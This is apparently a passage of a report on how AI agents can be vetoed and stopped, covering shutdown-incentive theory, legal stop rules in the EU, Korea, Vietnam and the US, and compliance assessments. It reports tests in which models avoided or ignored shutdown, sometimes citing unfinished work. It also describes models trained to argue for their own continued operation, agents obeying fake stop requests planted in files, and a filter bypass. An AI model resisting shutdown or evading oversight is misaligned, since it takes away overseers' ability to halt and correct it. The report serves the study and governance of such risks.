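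Conitzer's design assumes that every dangerous ability also lets the AI reach the button quickly. The developers would have to anticipate all these abilities, and he admits that they may get some wrong. The AI might also delay its shutdown to make sure it succeeds, and do harm in the meantime. If it did shut itself down, its owners might simply restart it with a stronger inner sandbox, which would defeat the purpose.

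The proposal is intended for AI far more capable than an invoice agent and would work badly in a finance department. An agent whose main goal was to be stopped might pay the wrong suppliers so that the supervisor would stop it. Conitzer also considers promising the AI a shutdown in return for good work, which would reduce that incentive as long as the supervisor could tell good work from bad.

He also warns that today's systems may not pursue a stated goal in any straightforward way, because a language model's output depends on its training as well as its prompt. His warning applies to all these theories, which show what an agent with certain preferences would have reason to do. Tests are needed to find out how actual models respond.

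### What tests have found

Some models have interfered with a shutdown in tests. In the most comprehensive of these tests, which Thorstad examines, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

The rates of resistance depended heavily on the instructions. With an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only with an instruction that shutdown had priority over everything else. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models always complied once the prompt included an explanation of how to shut down.

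Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence of a general tendency to resist. The models had a task to finish and no indication that the shutdown was more than an obstacle, and continuing would have caused no harm. That seems right, but a company can't count on every stop order being perfectly worded. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models in the same test resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important rules, than when it was in the user's message.

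Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, used more ordinary situations. They inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and recorded how models responded. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator.

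The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with real developers. Failure rates varied more between models than between these three kinds of test. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of tests on one set, while four of the seven models complied every time in the developer conversations.

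In the developer conversations, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. Sometimes the stated reason was unfinished work, as Russell's argument would suggest, but such explanations are weak evidence about causes, as was the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked. On one set of tasks, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent early in the recording to 1.2 per cent near the end. On another, it was highest in the middle.

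Without a signature check, the models ignored far more requests. In a smaller set of 4,200 tests, they failed to comply in about 12 per cent, mostly carrying on without comment. On one set of tasks, the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 was 23 per cent, compared with zero when it could check the signature.

But ignoring an unsigned stop request can be right. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents had to read, again without a signature check. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, and Fable 5 stopped for one. A finance department needs agents that obey real stop orders and ignore fake ones, because fraudsters can send stop orders too. Signing stop orders is therefore worth the effort, even though some models disobey signed orders.

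These tests are artificial too. In the two sets of programming tasks, the models only replied to a recording, and nobody carried out the commands they proposed. None of the tests involved payments. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, although outside judges found the scenarios based on real developer conversations harder to recognise as tests.

### Training an agent to accept a stop

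Training can make a model more or less willing to accept being shut down. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to argue for their own continued operation. The tendency carried over to 36 new scenarios and was strongest when the training examples included first-person reasons for continuing. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued clearly for staying on but didn't refuse or deceive anyone.

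Ordinary training may also have this effect unintentionally. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires from 2023 in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. It looks for a way to shift a small model towards accepting shutdown without changing its other answers. It also warns that choosing to keep running in a test doesn't prove a model has a motive to survive.

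A model that accepts a stop makes an orderly halt easier, for example by listing what remains undone. But the stop should not depend on the model's response, even if the model rarely fails to comply.

Small failure rates add up across many agents. If a company sends a stop request to forty agents and each ignores it 1.4 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one keeps running is 43 per cent. The failure rate may also be higher when stopping an agent matters most. A supervisor usually stops an agent because it is behaving strangely, and whatever caused that behaviour, such as a forged instruction or a lost rule, may also affect how it responds to the stop request. Tests on agents that are working normally are weak evidence of how a malfunctioning agent will respond. Perez finds that engineers have made real progress on resistance to interruption but have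 no robust solution.

A company can instead withdraw the agent's access to the bank, which doesn't require the model's cooperation. Suppose the agent ignores the supervisor's request 1.4 per cent of the time and the withdrawal fails 5 per cent of the time. If these failures are independent, both happen in 0.07 per cent of cases, or about once in 1,400 stops. But if the agent can change its own access rights, one fault could cause both to fail, and the company would lose most of the benefit of a second method.

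## Who has the legal right to veto or stop an agent

Whoever withdraws the payment agent's access to the bank needs the authority to do so. An IT administrator may be able to withdraw it but have no authority over payments, which may belong to a payments supervisor who can't withdraw the access. The company may also have a legal obligation, unknown to both of them, to stop the agent.

A law can create the capacity, the right, or the duty to stop an agent without creating the other two. The capacity is the technical means, such as a button or a revocable key. The right is the authority to use those means, even if someone objects. The duty is an obligation to use them, with consequences for anyone who doesn't.

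For an agent that only pays invoices, the right to stop comes mostly from ordinary private law. The manufacturer can stop using the software whenever it likes, and the supervisor can stop it within the authority the manufacturer has given her. But stopping the agent doesn't cancel the manufacturer's debts, so suppliers may still charge interest on late payments. Statutes add rights and duties for systems that can do more serious harm.

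Perez asks four questions about any such law: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. The last two are easy to confuse. A law might require strong evidence of danger but accept it from anyone, or it might allow a stop on suspicion alone, but only if the developer is the one who suspects danger.

### What Article 14 requires

Suppose the software firm also sells an agent that decides whether sole traders may buy the manufacturer's goods on credit. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is normally a high-risk use under the AI Act, so Article 14, on human oversight, applies to this agent.

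Article 14 regulates how the provider designs and supplies the system. Paragraph 3, as published on the European Commission's website, requires oversight measures that are "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". An agent that refuses credit on its own therefore needs stronger oversight than one that drafts a recommendation for a credit manager. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider could build in a cap on the credit that the agent can grant and specify that the deployer's credit manager reviews every refusal.

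Under paragraph 4(d), the people overseeing the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This comes close to a veto, but it doesn't expressly require the agent to wait. If the agent refuses an application and emails the trader a second later, the credit manager can reverse the refusal but has had no chance to disregard it. That may be enough for a decision that is easy to correct. But if nobody can reverse an action, point (d) has little effect unless the agent waits for a person before acting. The link to risk in paragraph 3 supports reading point (d) as requiring that wait.

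Point (e) requires that overseers can intervene or halt the system in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Perez notes that it also doesn't specify the order in which to halt a system's parts or which records to keep. For the credit agent, a safe state could mean that pending applications go to a person and that traders who already have credit can still place orders. The provider must work this out, assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation, and describe them in the instructions for use. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, adds that a system should have built-in constraints that it can't override.

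Article 14 requires a stop control but doesn't oblige anyone to use it, and Perez points out that the article doesn't give public authorities the power to use it.

Paragraph 5 contains the article's only rule that works like an approval gate. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. An officer who has only seconds to respond may well need that exception, but it can also remove the second check where a false match might lead to an arrest or a deportation.

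### Who has to act

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A clerk who needs her manager's approval to block a decision would probably lack the necessary authority.

The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

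If the credit manager notices that the agent refuses almost every applicant from one district, the manufacturer has to act without waiting for proof of discrimination, because a reason to suspect a risk is enough. But Perez objects that the regulated company itself judges whether it has reached that threshold. The provider writes the instructions, and the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find out what is wrong. The manufacturer's duty also covers only its own use of the agent, so the same agent can keep refusing applicants at other companies.

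Under Article 20, a provider with reason to consider that its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform its distributors and deployers, so one customer's report can lead to a stop for all customers.

If the market surveillance authority finds that a system breaks the Act, it can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, but the company may have up to fifteen working days to do so. An agent that handles 100 applications a day could decide 1,500 more in that time. If the company fails to act, the authority can itself prohibit or restrict the system. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use, so a recall can stop an agent that is already running.

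Perez's main criticism is that these rules set the order in which parties notify each other, but not the order in which they stop the system. The deployer tells the provider, and the provider tells its other customers, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are also in days, with a maximum of fifteen, or ten if someone has died.

The duties can also move to a company that is less able to carry them out. Suppose the manufacturer has its invoice agent assess customers' credit instead of buying the credit agent. This changes the invoice agent's intended purpose to a high-risk one, so the manufacturer becomes its provider under Article 25. The manufacturer then has the duty to correct or disable the agent, although the software firm may still run the servers. The Act requires the original provider to cooperate and give reasonable technical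 access, but Perez notes that this duty is aimed at assessing compliance, not at stopping the system. The manufacturer should therefore secure a contractual right to order a stop before it gives the agent the new task.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect. Most were originally due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, they now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit assessment, and the later one covers AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. Until then, a company that wants these safeguards has to adopt them voluntarily or put them in its contracts.

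### The right of the person affected

A sole trader who is refused credit can't use the manufacturer's stop button, but he has a right under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 already applies, whether or not the system is high-risk.

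There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the EU limited this option in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain the score.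 The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the person hasn't objected.

If the credit manager almost always follows the agent's recommendation, Article 22 may therefore still apply even though she approves each decision. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. A company could plant bad recommendations to show that its reviewers reject them, which would be better evidence than a log full of approvals.

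Most of the payment agent's work has no such effect on anyone. But if it automatically holds an €18,400 payment to a sole trader for suspected fraud, and he can't pay his rent, the hold could arguably count as a decision with a significant effect. So a safeguard that protects the company may itself need a human check. Article 22 lets him challenge only the decision about him and gives him no power over the agent, which can go on making the same mistake with other suppliers.

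In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting with a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. These changes would make it easier to let an agent decide on credit without prior review, though the applicant could still ask for a human afterwards. The separate bill that postponed the AI Act's duties did not change Article 22.

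### Whether Article 14 fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. In their view, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, its risks stay fairly stable, and each actor has a well-defined role. An agent can violate all three assumptions. For example, the credit agent might get access to a new database, change its behaviour as its memory grows, and pass some of its work to another firm's agent. They also argue that regulators who check only occasionally lack the tools to intervene in what an agent is doing.

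Legal scholars had doubts about the Act's human oversight rules before agents became common. Perez built his four questions partly on their work, including Melanie Fink's forthcoming commentary on Article 14. He also cites Lena Enqvist's observation that the Act "vests much trust in providers". This matters for the stop button because the provider decides what the button halts, what counts as safe and what the deployer learns about it. Perez complains that scholars study the roles people play in automated decisions without working out who may stop a system, on what evidence and with what review.

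Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that the Act already covers the risks of agents in principle, because it regulates AI systems by what they do and not by how developers build them. A technical standard applying Article 14 to agents would, by the logic of the article, have to address the oversight gap that many unsupervised steps create. They want access limits enforced outside the model, and they think a provider should start by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. For the credit agent, this list would show which actions need a gate and which connections a stop has to cut.

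They argue that some agents, but not all, can comply with the Act by design. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They also warn that reinforcement learning may lead an agent to evade oversight.

The standards that would help providers do this were unfinished when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026. The draft on human oversight was a confidential working document, and the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. The Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Future Society, a policy organisation, predicted that the standards would probably not fully cover agents' risks. *Regulating AI Agents* isn't independent of that assessment, because two of its three authors work at The Future Society.

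Good design can give the credit manager a gate, a cap and a stop that works throughout the manufacturer's own systems. It can't make another firm halt an agent that has taken over part of the work, or give a regulator powers that the Act doesn't provide. Article 14 therefore seems workable for an agent with a fixed set of tools and one company in charge. It is much less workable for an agent that can enlist other companies' agents.

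### Stop rules in other laws

Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance, including laws, treaties, technical standards and company frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain any binding stop requirement, and only three of these apply to systems in operation: the EU AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law.

The first figure depends partly on how he counts. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would raise the share with a binding requirement from 7 in 40 to 7 in 28. Others, such as technical standards and companies' own frameworks, don't have the force of law. But his definition of a stop requirement is broad. It includes a California rule that makes AI companies revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label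 its output as AI-generated. That has little to do with halting a dangerous agent, so the figure of three is more useful.

Under South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function it was never required to build. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and it isn't clear which agency should act. A second Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

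Perez considers Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law on who has to stop a system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also demand a suspension or recall without waiting to see whether the company acts. Systems already running have at least a year to comply, but the state can ask for their suspension earlier if it determines that they risk causing serious harm.

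Different companies often control different parts of an agent, but none of the forty instruments provides for halting a system at several places at once. Perez found no law in force that names the servers, the processors or the power supply. The voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding a model in some circumstances, but not for halting one that is already running.

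### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no general federal law on stopping AI systems. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report critical incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. But Perez notes that neither law gives the office that receives these reports the power to halt a model.

The AI Kill Switch Act would create such a power. Congressman Ted Lieu, a Democrat, announced the bill on 23 July 2026 in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*. His co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, is a Republican. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that this includes blocking new requests, cutting off users, reducing computing power and disabling individual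 capabilities.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a "covered incident". Examples include an AI system that sabotages a shutdown or hides its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, and the developer would have to carry it out, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had done so. The bill gives the government the right to order a stop, and gives the developer the capacity to stop the system and the duty to obey. It also covers evidence and confirmation, which the EU's stop rules largely leave open.

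Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would cover few companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A firm that sells invoice agents would rarely qualify, though the company that supplies its model might. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, which is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year but about 15 per cent of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion.

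The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. It covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began in an internal test and used an unreleased model.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse. Besides his Republican co-sponsor, the Republican Brett Guthrie also backs a kill-switch requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Lieu will join the House leadership in January,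 so he could probably revive the bill if it lapses.

Two other proposals are less far-reaching:

- The AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models but leave its use to the companies. Senator John Kennedy tried to speed it through the Senate on 16 September by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. The objection blocked the shortcut and did not defeat the bill itself.
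- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidelines for finding, tracking and controlling agents. It is the closest of the three to the payment agent's situation, but guidelines alone don't give anyone a new right to stop an agent. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that its sponsors announced it on 9 September but had not formally introduced it a week later.

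Paul's question is fair because some systems are more dangerous when they stop than when they run. A broad mandate could require a switch that a hospital should almost never use. The Kill Switch Act largely avoids this problem through its high thresholds and graduated measures.

States can also demand a stop control in the contract when they buy AI, without waiting for Congress. On 23 September Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered safeguards for the state's AI purchases, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. A manufacturer with enough bargaining power can also demand a stop control when it buys software.

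Perez's four questions show how much the existing and proposed rules differ:

| Rule | What it can stop | Who acts | Evidence needed | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The running system | The person overseeing it may act | None specified | The overseer's |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer's own use | The deployer must act | Reason to consider that normal use may present a risk | The deployer's, guided by the provider's instructions |
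| AI Act, Article 20 | The product, for all customers | The provider must act | Reason to consider that it breaks the Act | Mainly the provider's |
| GDPR, Article 22 | One decision about one person | The affected person may contest it | A solely automated decision with a significant effect | The affected person's, about his own case |
| South Korea, emergency shutdown | The running system | Any central agency may order it | Imminent harm to life or body | The agency's |
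| Vietnam, Law on AI | The running system | Developers and providers must act; authorities may order it | A serious incident | The companies' and the authorities' |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A model, access to it or one capability | Homeland Security may order it; the developer must obey | A covered incident | The developer's reports and the government's findings |

Suppliers and other outsiders barely appear in the last column, although they may be the first to notice a wrong payment. Anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. A company can do better by writing its own rules to accept suppliers' complaints as grounds for pausing the agent.

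### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The largest recent shutdown of an AI service in the United States did not rely on any AI law. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the two models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from everyone.

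Perez uses the case to show that having an off switch settles little. Anthropic could cut off access, and the government claimed the right to order it to do so under export-control powers, but they disagreed about the evidence. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the filters. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The order remains unpublished, so outsiders can't judge whether the evidence was good enough. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear and fair process set out in law.

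If the manufacturer's payment agent had been running on Fable 5, the payments supervisor could have stopped it at any time, but she couldn't have kept it running after Anthropic withdrew the model. Anthropic could have halted the model for every customer, but it couldn't have canceled a payment that the agent program had already sent to the bank. The Commerce Department could have given Anthropic an order, but it couldn't have operated the model or the agent program.

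If the model's provider stops the model, the customer's agent is also unlikely to be left in a safe state. The agent program would still have access to the bank and might be halfway through moving supplier records. Anthropic wouldn't know about the unfinished work, and the supervisor might not know why the agent had stopped working. The agent program should therefore treat the loss of its model as a command to stop in an orderly way, and it should alert the supervisor.

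Anthropic restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a new filter against the demonstrated method. Perez sees this as a structured restart, which stop laws barely address. But the model was unavailable to customers for twelve full working days. A company that used it to process 200 invoices a day would have built up a backlog of 2,400. To avoid a backlog, it would have needed five clerks, each handling 40 invoices a day.

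Switching to another model would have been faster, but the company would have had to return to its original review thresholds, which would have given the supervisor extra work just when suppliers were asking to be paid.

Few stop rules account for these costs. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could require a developer to move dependent services to a backup or to an earlier version of the system. This would protect customers better than a sudden withdrawal, unless the earlier version had the same fault.

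The manufacturer can't prevent such an order by contract, and it may get almost no warning. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. But the manufacturer can require the software firm to keep a second model tested and ready, and to pass on any notice of withdrawal immediately.

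## How AI Act readiness assessments set limits on autonomous action

From December 2027, a provider that sells a high-risk agent in the EU will have to show that people can oversee and stop it. Many companies want to know earlier whether they would pass. A readiness assessment is a voluntary check of whether a system and its owner would meet the AI Act, done before any formal procedure. A company can do one itself with a questionnaire or pay a consultant.

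An assessor usually starts with a statement of scope, which lists the uses the assessment covers. Limits on autonomous action often appear there, in a line such as "Decision automation without operator oversight is out of scope." A customer may conclude that the agent can't act alone, but the line by itself doesn't prevent the agent from doing so.

### Four assessments that are easy to confuse

| Assessment | Who makes it | When | What it is for |
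|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness assessment | Anyone | Any time | Finding gaps before a formal procedure |
| Classification under Article 6(4) | The provider | Before sale or first use | Explaining why a system with a use on the Act's high-risk list is not high-risk |
| Conformity assessment | Usually the provider, in some cases an independent body | Before sale or first use, and again after a substantial modification | Showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements |
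| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Certain deployers | Before first use | Identifying whom the system could harm and how the deployer will respond |

The readiness assessment has no legal force. A good result doesn't entitle the provider to put the CE mark on its product, and a market surveillance authority can ignore it. The assessment can still matter in practice because a customer can copy its conditions into a contract.

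The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight. It is compulsory for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. The manufacturer would need one for an agent that assesses people's credit but not for an agent that screens its job applicants, though an applicant may have more to lose.

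### Questions about veto and stop controls

An expert group set up by the European Commission published the forerunner of today's questionnaires, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020, before the Commission had proposed the Act. Its questions cover whether a person is in or on the loop, whether overseers have been trained, and whether there is a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. A company can truthfully answer yes to the last question even if nobody has ever used the button.

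The human oversight guide from AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, came out of a pilot project in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. AESIA wants a mechanism for deactivating an agent immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and mentions a continuity plan for restoring the agent's work. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It advises against relying on someone who can only reverse actions afterwards, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo.

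AESIA illustrates this with two invented systems. One calculates doses for an insulin pump, and a doctor must validate or adjust each dose before the patient refills the pump. The other proposes amounts of public aid for families, and an official must validate each amount. Both examples describe approval gates, and neither covers stopping the system.

The pump shows why that omission is serious. Deactivating it immediately could leave a patient without insulin, so a safe state might be to continue the last dose the doctor approved and alert both the patient and the doctor. Even that could be wrong if the patient's blood sugar has changed since. The provider has to settle this with doctors in advance, and a requirement for "immediate deactivation" doesn't prompt it to.

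AESIA also lists 32 documents that can help a company show compliance. The last is a manual on how the deployer can interrupt the system. Nothing on the list covers how long an interruption takes, what condition it leaves the system in, or whether anyone has tried it. AESIA's advice on records is more useful. The system should log both the action it proposed or took and the action the responsible person finally took, so an assessor can count how often people disagree with the system. For self-assessment, AESIA refers companies to a separate questionnaire on the Act's main obligations.

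The AI Act Compliance Checker, an online tool from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, contains no questions about vetoes, overrides or stops. Its printed version, *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025), has 15 questions about the company's role, any changes it has made to the system, and the system's risk class. The omission is reasonable because the tool identifies which rules apply and doesn't test whether a company meets them.

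But the tool can miss a requirement. Its only question about the fundamental rights impact assessment is whether the company is a public body or provides public services. A manufacturer that uses an agent to assess people's credit would answer no and wrongly conclude that it doesn't need the assessment.

### The draft standard on human oversight

A technical standard could replace such general questions with specific requirements. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the part of the Act that the standard covers.

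AESIA's guide describes a draft called prEN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but that description is now out of date. The May 2026 version from the European standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is titled "Part 1: Logging". The drafters have submitted it to national standards bodies for comment, a stage called enquiry. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, links it to Article 12, the Act's rule on logging, and notes that it is not final.

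A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. In March, the Serbian standards body, ISS (2026), approved a national project based on it that covers transparency and human oversight. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August and was open for comments until 7 October.

Neither draft gives providers a presumption of conformity yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard and describes the rest as under development. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), that standard covers providers' quality management systems. In *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), WITNESS, a human rights organisation with a seat on the committees, expects the others by early 2027 and reports that company representatives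 hold most of the seats.

An assessor can't yet measure a stop control against a finished standard. Citing the current prEN 18229-1 as the standard for stop controls would be a mistake, because it is a draft about logs.

### What a scope exclusion achieves

The line "Decision automation without operator oversight is out of scope" has two possible meanings. It may mean that the assessor didn't examine what happens when the agent runs unattended, which leaves the customer with no assurance about the most dangerous way of using it. The line limits the agent's use only if it means that the provider doesn't intend anyone to run the agent unattended.

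The second reading has legal effect only if the limit is part of the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A provider can make human approval a condition of use by stating it in these materials, but a condition that appears only in a consultant's report isn't part of the intended purpose.

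Providers also have to be consistent about the limit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly useful without consistently excluding those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may be a demanding standard for general-purpose products whose advertised uses include recruitment. The standard seems fair, because a provider whose sales video shows its agent ranking applicants would struggle to claim that it never intended that use.

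A provider can still be responsible for a use it has consistently excluded. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. The provider of a high-risk system must address the risks of such misuse, and Article 14 requires human oversight to guard against them.

Providers can easily foresee that some users will run agents unattended. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. If a screening agent has an "approve all" setting, some recruiters with 400 applications and a deadline will use it. The provider can remove the setting or make the agent stop proposing decisions when no recruiter has opened one for an hour, and either change is more effective than a sentence in the manual.

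A customer that ignores the exclusion and runs a high-risk screening agent unattended breaks its duty to follow the provider's instructions. It might also become the provider if removing the review step counts as a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider's conformity assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance. It doesn't become the provider through a change of purpose, because the agent is still used for recruitment and was already high-risk.

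A company more clearly becomes the provider under Article 25 if it buys an agent that only schedules interviews and uses it to rank applicants. The same would be true of the manufacturer if it used its invoice agent to assess credit. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these cases.

The payment agent isn't high-risk in any case. The manufacturer should still write the limit down, but mainly to protect its own money.

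### Why a veto doesn't change the risk class

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk agent remains high-risk even if a person can veto everything it proposes. The classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and a reviewer doesn't change that purpose. For example, the Commission considers a tool that ranks job applicants high-risk because the ranking is a primary input for recruiters' decisions, even though they may review and override it.

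A good veto helps the provider meet Article 14, but the agent stays in the same high-risk class as one whose output recruiters approve without reading. The provider classifies the system before selling it, when nobody knows how carefully customers will review its output. Having a veto does not ensure careful review, since the testers who blocked only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands also had one. If a veto were enough to leave the high-risk class, almost any provider could add a button and avoid the rules that require the veto to work.

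A provider can't avoid the class by dividing the work among agents either. Suppose one agent files CVs, a second extracts qualifications, and a third compares them with the job requirements and proposes a shortlist. The first agent might be exempt on its own, but under the draft all three count as a single system if their combined purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The Commission expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. A component can stay outside only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to the decision, as with an agent that books interviews after a recruiter has chosen the candidates.

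The real way out is Article 6(3), which exempts a system with a listed use if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment without materially influencing the result.

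In the second and third conditions, a person finishes the assessment before the system starts. With a veto, the agent first proposes a decision and the person then reacts to it. Human involvement can therefore help to show that a task is minor, but adding a person to a task that isn't minor doesn't make it minor.

None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour. An agent that scores applicants' suitability from their CVs normally does this.

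| Recruitment tool | Class in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks bar membership numbers against an official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| Writes a job description from requirements set by a recruiter | Exempt | It has little influence on who gets the job |
| Writes the requirements itself | High-risk | It can affect applicants' chances |
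| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised data | Exempt | People have already made the decisions |
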